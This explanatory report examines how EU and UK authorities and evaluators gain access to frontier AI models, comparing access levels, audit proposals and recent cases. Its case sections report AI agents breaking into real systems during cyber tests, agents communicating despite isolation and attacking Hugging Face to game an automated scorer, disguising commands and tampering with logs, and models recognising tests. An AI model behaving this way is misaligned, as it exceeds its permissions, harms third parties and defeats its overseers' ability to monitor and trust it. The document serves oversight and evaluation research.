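# Supervisory access to frontier AI models in the EU and the UK

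## What supervisory access is and who seeks it

Supervisory access is access to an AI model, or to information about it, that a public authority obtains to check safety or compliance. Authorities seek it mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, build most of these models. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers because it covers any company that places a model on the EU market.

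The developer of a frontier model holds almost all the evidence about it. Its staff chose the training data, ran the safety tests and decided which results to publish. Outsiders can use the finished model, if the company sells it, and read the system card, in which the company describes the model and its tests. An authority that sees only this material must take the company's safety claims on trust.

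Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when Astra refuses a task in a test of its abilities, nobody can tell from the refusal whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating what the model can do but avoids missing a dangerous ability. The choice is defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but an official who has only the system card cannot repeat the test on a safeguards-off version (one without refusal training or filters) to see what Astra would have done.

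News of incidents often comes from the developer too. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, civil society groups complained more broadly that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for instance about test results and the computing power used.

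### What an authority may want to see

An authority may seek access to the model itself, its weights, the developer's evaluations and documentation, or the developer's staff and premises. Each kind of access lets the authority answer different questions, and a developer can grant one while refusing the rest.

Access to the model lets officials run their own tests. Most tests do not require a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help and alter it, for example by training it not to refuse requests, so developers guard the weights closely.

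Documentation covers what a test of the finished model cannot reveal, such as what the company trained it on and what its own testers found. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which includes source code, training data, deployment details and findings from internal evaluations. The paper also warns that this access varies widely in depth, since a short public summary of a model tells an auditor much less than full records of its training and testing.

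Access to people and premises matters because records are incomplete. An engineer can explain why the company stopped testing when it did, and an inspector on site can see who has access to the model weights. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

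An authority with access only to the model might discover a dangerous ability and never learn that the company had found it months earlier. If it had only the company's documents, it would know what the company found but could not check whether the tests were sound.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Access to the model itself comes in degrees. The usual names for them come from software testing and computer security.

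Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing only its outputs. An official might ask for help breaking into a bank's network and read the reply. If the reply is a refusal, the official cannot tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, this kind of access hides the system's components.

White-box access means being able to inspect and alter a model's weights and internal activity. The same official could use it to look for the pattern of activity that accompanies a refusal, suppress that pattern, and ask about the bank's network again.

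Grey-box access is anything between the two. The official might see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, and notice that the refusal was only slightly more likely than a helpful answer. Grey-box access can also include the model's full reasoning text, which companies often hide from customers, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) through a developer-controlled interface.

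An auditor can test a model with white-box tools without holding a copy of its weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any process they like on the model, but only indirectly. In practice, a tester could send code to the developer, whose machines would run it on the model and return the results. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of access levels, this arrangement allows everything that full white-box access does except copying the weights. Auditors can fine-tune the model, study its internal mechanisms, and run attacks that use its internal calculations to find inputs that defeat its safeguards. An authority can therefore ask for very deep scrutiny and leave the weights where they are, which avoids creating a second copy that someone could steal.

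Papers define the types of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classes source code and training methods as outside-the-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes both in white-box access, though usually not the training data. A company's statement that it gave an authority "white-box access" is therefore unclear unless the company lists what it handed over.

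The two papers also disagree less than they seem to about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box queries are useful but argue that they are not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also notes that, limits on resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Developers therefore have the most commercial reason to refuse the access that would be most useful to an authority.

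### Regulators, government evaluators and private evaluators

A regulator enforces law and can order companies to comply and penalise those that do not. The EU's regulator for frontier models is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It deals with providers, the AI Act's word for companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. These providers must act against the risk that a model escapes human control, manipulates people, weakens cybersecurity or undermines fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

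Until August 2026 the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes, and each power is backed by fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the delays that arose when 27 national authorities had to enforce the EU's data protection law. Staffing is the weak point. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

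A government evaluator tests models and advises ministers, but it does not enforce anything. The main example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It produces research. For example, after Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise during an AISI cyber test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation to study why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

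AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), and only legislation could change that. Putting AISI on a statutory footing might not be enough. The government told MPs that it would do so to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

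The UK has regulators with legal powers, but each covers a sector or a type of harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. Ministers have preferred this arrangement. When a minister was asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, he or she replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Oversight at the point of use suits a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but is less suited to a danger that exists in the model before anyone has put it to a particular use. Many of these regulators also lack resources, powers and technical expertise, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

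Private evaluators are companies and non-profits that test models, often by arrangement with the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name two that work in the UK, Apollo Research and Faculty AI. A private evaluator may have more expertise than a public body, but on its own it has only the access rights that its agreement with the developer provides. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation. Three of the paper's writers worked at Apollo Research, which would use the deeper access the paper argues for. The AI Office can extend its own authority to independent experts by appointing them to carry out an evaluation, and the provider must then give them access.

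### Three questions to ask of every case

Reports that an authority "tested" or "reviewed" a model cover events that differ widely in what the authority saw, when it saw it, and by what right.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It used a legal power to request information, rather than the model itself, from companies already supplying the EU market. AISI, by contrast, usually tests the model itself, before release and with the developer's consent.

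The timing of access matters because an authority that finds a fault before release can still ask the developer to fix it or delay the release. After release, people are already using the model, and if the company has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The danger starts before release, though, because companies first use new models internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

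Whether supervisory access lasts depends on the right it rests on. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time in early September 2026, with the model Mythos 5.1. Later that month, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. AISI had no legal right to access in either case.

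The UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, drew the opposite lesson in December, arguing that Britain might lose access to frontier models altogether if it made testing before release a legal duty, and that no single country could pass such a law alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, contrasts this with the view of Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's fear is reasonable for a country that hosts few frontier developers, but it is a weaker argument for relying on consent because Britain lost early access in September without having passed any law.

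### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: At the Bletchley Park summit, developers agree to submit new models to the AI Safety Institute, as MPs later recalled in a statement carried by Wired-Gov.
- May 2024: MPs voice concern at reports that the institute could not get some of the promised models, according to Computer Weekly.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
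- February 2025: The UK government renames the institute the AI Security Institute.
- August 2025: The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply, a year before the Commission can enforce them.
- 22 July 2026: The prime minister moves AISI to the Cabinet Office and breaks up its former department, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out.
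- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers take effect.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information.
- 9 September 2026: News breaks that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release.
- 24 September 2026: Politico reports the White House request to hold back new models from AISI.
- 12 October 2026: A UK minister confirms that AISI is testing the latest models again, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).
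- 18 November 2026: The Commons committee names the lack of statutory powers for model access as a critical gap.
- November 2026: The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk.
- 6 December 2026: Reynolds rejects a legal duty to have models independently tested before release.

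## What evaluators can learn from each kind of access

An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can show that the model has a dangerous ability but can rarely show that it lacks one. Each further kind of access makes such an ability easier to rule out or lets the evaluator answer a different question. This section covers the kinds of access in order, from what any customer has to what normally only the developer's employees see.

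### The ordinary interface and the safeguards-off version

An evaluator who uses the ordinary interface learns how the product treats its users. If the product helps with an attack, that proves there is a problem, even without a theory of the model's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that such tests do not depend on how a system works inside. An authority can therefore run the same tests on several developers' models and compare the results.

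A failed attempt is much harder to interpret than a successful one because, as with Astra's refusals, the model may have had the ability and not used it. Query limits can also leave an evaluator with too few results to be statistically meaningful, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Evaluators can use a safeguards-off version to test what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Developers can switch off the filters around the model, supply a version that never had refusal training, or do both. An evaluator needs to know which, because a model without filters may still refuse. Running the same tests with and without safeguards also shows how much protection the safeguards give. Some developers publish only the results with safeguards on, which makes a system look less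 dangerous than it would be if someone got past the safeguards.

AISI's cyber test of Mythos 5 was a test of this kind. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With the safeguards on, it might never have got far enough into the exercise for anyone to see this behaviour. The test also caused harm, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

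### Reasoning text and output probabilities

Even without safeguards, a model may fail a task deliberately. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read all of it can often tell whether this happened. The reasoning may also show that the model recognised the exercise as a test. Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in testing might not carry over to real use for this reason.

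Reasoning text is evidence of why a model acted, but it isn't a complete record of the computation, and it may be getting less useful. As Martino Lena points out, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released Astra anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

Output probabilities help evaluators measure how often a model would do something rare. Suppose the chance that a model begins its answer with a particular harmful phrase is one in 10,000. An evaluator who sees only finished answers would have to ask the question tens of thousands of times to estimate that figure, but one who sees the probabilities can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in the phrase. If the phrase has three words with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, the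 result is 0.0001.

The method works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks to check, and a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways. It still makes estimates more precise for the same number of queries. Developers have reason to be careful about sharing these probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

### Fine-tuning, internal activity and weights

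By fine-tuning a model, evaluators can learn which abilities a small amount of extra training would bring back. Refusal training often hides an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or whose weights the developer has published, but it also indicates what a thief could do with stolen weights.

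Training can give a model a new ability as well as reveal one it already had, so evaluators have to interpret the result with care. A model that produces expert work after training on a handful of examples almost certainly had the ability already, but one trained on thousands of worked solutions may have learned it from them.

Access to a model's internal activity helps an evaluator look for problems that no test question has triggered. The evaluator can use the model's internals to calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, which makes searching for failures more efficient than guessing. The evaluator can also alter the internal activity directly, which can expose some hidden behaviours that are very hard to trigger with any text.

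White-box access can also help evaluators look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. With black-box access, an evaluator can only collect conversations in which the model did not do so. An evaluator with white-box access can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect whether a user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't adapt its answers to them. But the classifier might simply be poor, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

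The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from models with published weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model, so claims about its value for the models that most concern authorities are still partly predictions. The main benefit of holding a copy of the weights would be that the evaluator would not have to rely on the developer's machines to run the tests faithfully.

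### Internal records and staff

Only records and people can show what a company knew about its model and whether staff followed the company's own rules.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives examples of what a company's records can contain. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights several lapses that the company disclosed, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting unrestricted agents work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. An evaluator could have queried the finished model for months without learning of either. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that it had previously missed.

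That gap is a reason to request records but also to be cautious about relying on them, because a developer cannot hand over what it does not know about. A request from outside can prompt the developer to look again. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

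Records are also the main way to learn about models that a company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The public can't query those agents.

Staff can explain the company's decisions and also save an evaluator a great deal of time. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an evaluator without staff help has to repeat that work.

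### The 2024 case against black-box audits

The debate over how much access evaluators need predates the AI Act. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on the draft Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quoted this claim in early 2024 and called it unsubstantiated.

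Their central objection was that auditors can try only some of the inputs a model accepts, so the results depend on what the auditors think to ask. The usual test sets tend to miss rare failures and hidden triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Even when a black-box test finds a fault, it gives little guidance on how to fix it, and training the model on the examples that failed may leave the cause in place.

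Part of this criticism has since changed the access evaluators get. They now often see a model's reasoning and sometimes get a version with the safeguards off. The objection that evaluators can ask only a finite number of questions still holds, although with enough questions they can at least quantify the remaining uncertainty.

### How many tests a deadline allows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and an evaluator runs *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

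(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

The evaluator therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. At 1,000 trials an hour, that takes 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous running. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. A full week at the same speed allows 168,000 trials, which can rule out only rates above 1 in 56,000. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the evaluator would then need about 474,000 trials, or nearly 20 days, to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

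A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 matters for a popular product. If people held ten million conversations with the model each day, it would fail a hundred times a day.

Testing agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, takes far longer than asking a model single questions, so evaluators can run fewer of these tests in the same time. Even if all 43 of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 had finished without a failure, AISI could have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%.

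The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Someone trying to defeat the safeguards keeps searching for a question that works rather than picking questions at random, so a low average failure rate doesn't show that the safeguards will stop them. More queries can't replace the deeper kinds of access for assessing this risk.

Rate limits and deadlines are part of the scope of access, along with the type of model and the documents, because a developer could provide every model and document an authority asked for and still prevent a firm conclusion by allowing only 50 queries an hour or opening the interface three days before release. EU rules on access to the model cover latency and throughput, the speed and volume of its answers.

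### Proposals for levels of access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. They wrote partly in response to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show they meet their AI Act duties. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that involves, and they propose three levels of access.

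Access Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access, basic information about the model and its safeguards, and at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. In the paper, black-box access includes versions of the model with safeguards off and the full reasoning text, which others would call grey-box access. Level 2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods, and might suit a model much more capable than the last. Level 3 also gives evaluators full access to the model's internal activity, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

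The paper links these levels to the Code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is the paper's own interpretation, and it acknowledges that others are possible. It also relies on public information about what companies provide, so private arrangements may already go further. Its judgement that developers can provide Level 2 access is better supported, because companies had already offered most of the components of that level separately.

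One kind of access can only partly make up for another. Probabilities let an evaluator reach a firm estimate with fewer queries, which helps when time is short. But extra documents help little if the evaluator has no time to read them, and even the full training data may not reveal a hidden trigger that a white-box test would find.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusion a reader wants to rely on. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be about a company as a whole, including whether the auditor could detect deliberate deception.

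| Level | Typical access and duration | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, with reasoning text and probabilities; some internal information; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
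| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records and interviews; months | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything; several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
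| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including short-notice inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. They described their cost figures as loose estimates.

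Auditing the whole company matters because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A company may run dozens of versions, some of them internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. It may also loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public interface well but leave its research systems exposed.

Neither proposal provides much independent support for the 2024 paper, since Stephen Casper helped to write all three. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would have more work if companies adopted its proposal. The distinction between access and assurance is useful anyway, because an authority with white-box access to one model for a fortnight could run excellent tests on it and still know very little about the company.

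### When black-box tests and good documents are enough

Deep access is expensive, slow and risky, and an authority with few staff might do better with black-box tests and good documentation. METR's work before the release of two Anthropic models partly supports that view.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 through an interface on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to measure the limits of its abilities, but its results were consistent with the recent trend, as was a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Queries and a little documentation were enough to reach this useful but cautious conclusion.

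The assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September relied more on documents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also gave METR access to the model, with visible reasoning, for ten business days, half the Code's usual minimum. METR used this access to run a few tests of its own. For a model that closely resembles its predecessor, this seems a reasonable way to use limited time. But the assessment depended mainly on information that Anthropic had chosen and supplied, and Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary.

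Black-box tests and documents are often enough to judge whether an update is much more capable than the previous model, or whether a product gives bad answers at a noticeable rate. They are a poor basis for claims about very rare failures or about abilities that a model may be hiding. Evaluators also can't use them to confirm that the documents are accurate. For example, a black-box test of a model doesn't check a company's description of how it monitors its own AI agents.

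### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A METR review published in October 2026 covered monitoring, among other subjects. Anthropic had claimed in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The public version, *Risk Report* (2026), has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including automated checks after the event, measures that block certain actions, and the limitations of both. Anthropic gave the reviewers the internal version.

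In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

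An official who read only the public report could have reached the same verdict of "low" but misunderstood the reason for it. The reason matters because a safety argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model.

The reviewers also worked only from the internal report, so they could not test the monitoring themselves or compare the report's examples with the underlying logs. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during the company's review.

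In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the section on AI that automates AI research. METR saw much more this time, because Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

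Deeper access still left some evidence hard to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers learned METR's conclusions but could not judge the main reasons for them. A public authority would face a milder version of this problem, since it could act on evidence it could not publish.

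### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity test, was harder for outside evaluators to investigate because they had to reconstruct what a large number of AI agents had done and why. OpenAI let two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days in July and August (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

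The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and the contents of a message board the agents had used to communicate. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also supplied a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help them analyse the data. Its cyber filters hindered this work until OpenAI provided access without them.

The amount of access mattered here too. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and no human team could have read them in six days. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the limit on the analysis model from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits.

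Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the agents' main aim in attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The reasoning text also showed that some agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

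No interface test would have revealed this, and the first batch of records revealed only part of it. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a much larger one for the third visit. They tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the set for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An authority could use the same check on any set of records that a company has selected.

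Another weakness of the records was that the agents had tried to tamper with them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their commands. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that agents had successfully altered logs elsewhere.

The investigators could say a lot about what happened, but limits on their access and scope meant they could say very little about whether it would happen again. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and depended on its staff to retrieve data. The agreed scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour.

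They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the incident. METR caught it making errors and too readily accepting the agents' own account of their actions. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

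Critics consider that dependence a basic flaw. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to Anthropic's plan to give evaluators such as METR "employee-like access", arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only such authority there as Anthropic could withdraw. The criticism is fair about authority, but the access can still be useful, since METR contradicted Anthropic in its reviews of the company's monitoring and warning threshold. A regulator with a legal right to the same records would be freer to publish an unwelcome finding, because it would not need the company to invite it back.

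## The United Kingdom's testing by agreement since 2023

AISI obtains frontier models by asking developers for them. Two international statements and several memoranda with individual companies set out the understanding behind these requests, but give few details about access.

### The Bletchley statement and the Seoul commitments

At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the published statement from that session, contains no promise by any company to submit new models to the institute, although MPs later remembered the outcome that way. The participants recognised the importance of working together on tests and of assessing the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed". The UK presented the institute as its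 own contribution and said its first goal was to have tests ready for the next generation of models.

The companies may have committed to more in private. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed during the summit to open their systems for testing before release, but the statement does not include the terms of any such agreement.

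The statement also makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries". The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgements to the companies alone. But American companies build most of the leading models, so on this wording the US government is mainly responsible for ensuring that they are tested. Governments also plan to share results, where they can do so safely, with countries where the model will be in use, and those countries remain responsible for protecting their own citizens. Britain could cite these passages when asking for test results, but they give it no right of access to a model.

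Sixteen companies made more detailed commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The promises about outside scrutiny are much weaker. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They should share information too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again as appropriate. They must also explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all". A company could therefore keep these promises without ever giving AISI a model, as long as it explained its approach and had some other outsider test the model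 for dangers.

The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the sixteen signatories has its headquarters in the UK. Google DeepMind is headquartered there, but the signatory was Google. AISI can still receive information if a company chooses to treat it as a trusted actor.

### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

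In February 2025 Dario Amodei and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of it concerns using AI in public services, supporting start-ups and securing the supply chain for advanced AI. One clause mentions AISI and commits the two sides to continue "their research collaboration to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems", but it does not list any models or types of access.

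The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase allows for a separate, binding contract, for example on confidentiality or the handling of an unreleased model. If such a contract exists, the public cannot judge from the memorandum alone how secure AISI's access is.

OpenAI (2025) announced its own memorandum with the government that July. DBTA's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner to Accelerate AI Innovation* describes it as containing "non-binding commitments to explore" various projects, including expanding the company's partnership with AISI to exchange more technical information. OpenAI was already sharing frontier models with AISI for safety evaluations, according to TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*, so AISI had obtained that access without the memorandum. AISI has since expanded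 its work with Google DeepMind through a memorandum on research.

The Bletchley statement, the Seoul commitments and the Anthropic memorandum all leave out the terms that would matter most in a dispute. None gives AISI access to weights, which the Seoul text mentions only as something companies must protect from theft. They set no deadline for delivering a model, so a company could do so two days before launch and still be cooperating. They also include no right for AISI to publish its findings and no remedy if a company stops taking part.

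### From late access in 2024 to deeper access in 2025

The first public sign of trouble came in late April 2024, nearly six months after Bletchley, when Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet provided the early access they had agreed to. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". This did not answer the question, since the Seoul text added no duty to give AISI a model.

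Cooperation with the United States helped the UK's testing. In spring 2024 the two governments agreed that their safety institutes would develop tests together and exchange staff, as the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* sets out. Late that year the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both developers agreed to let them test the model itself before release. The institutes published their findings only after the models had launched, too late for customers to consider them on the first day.

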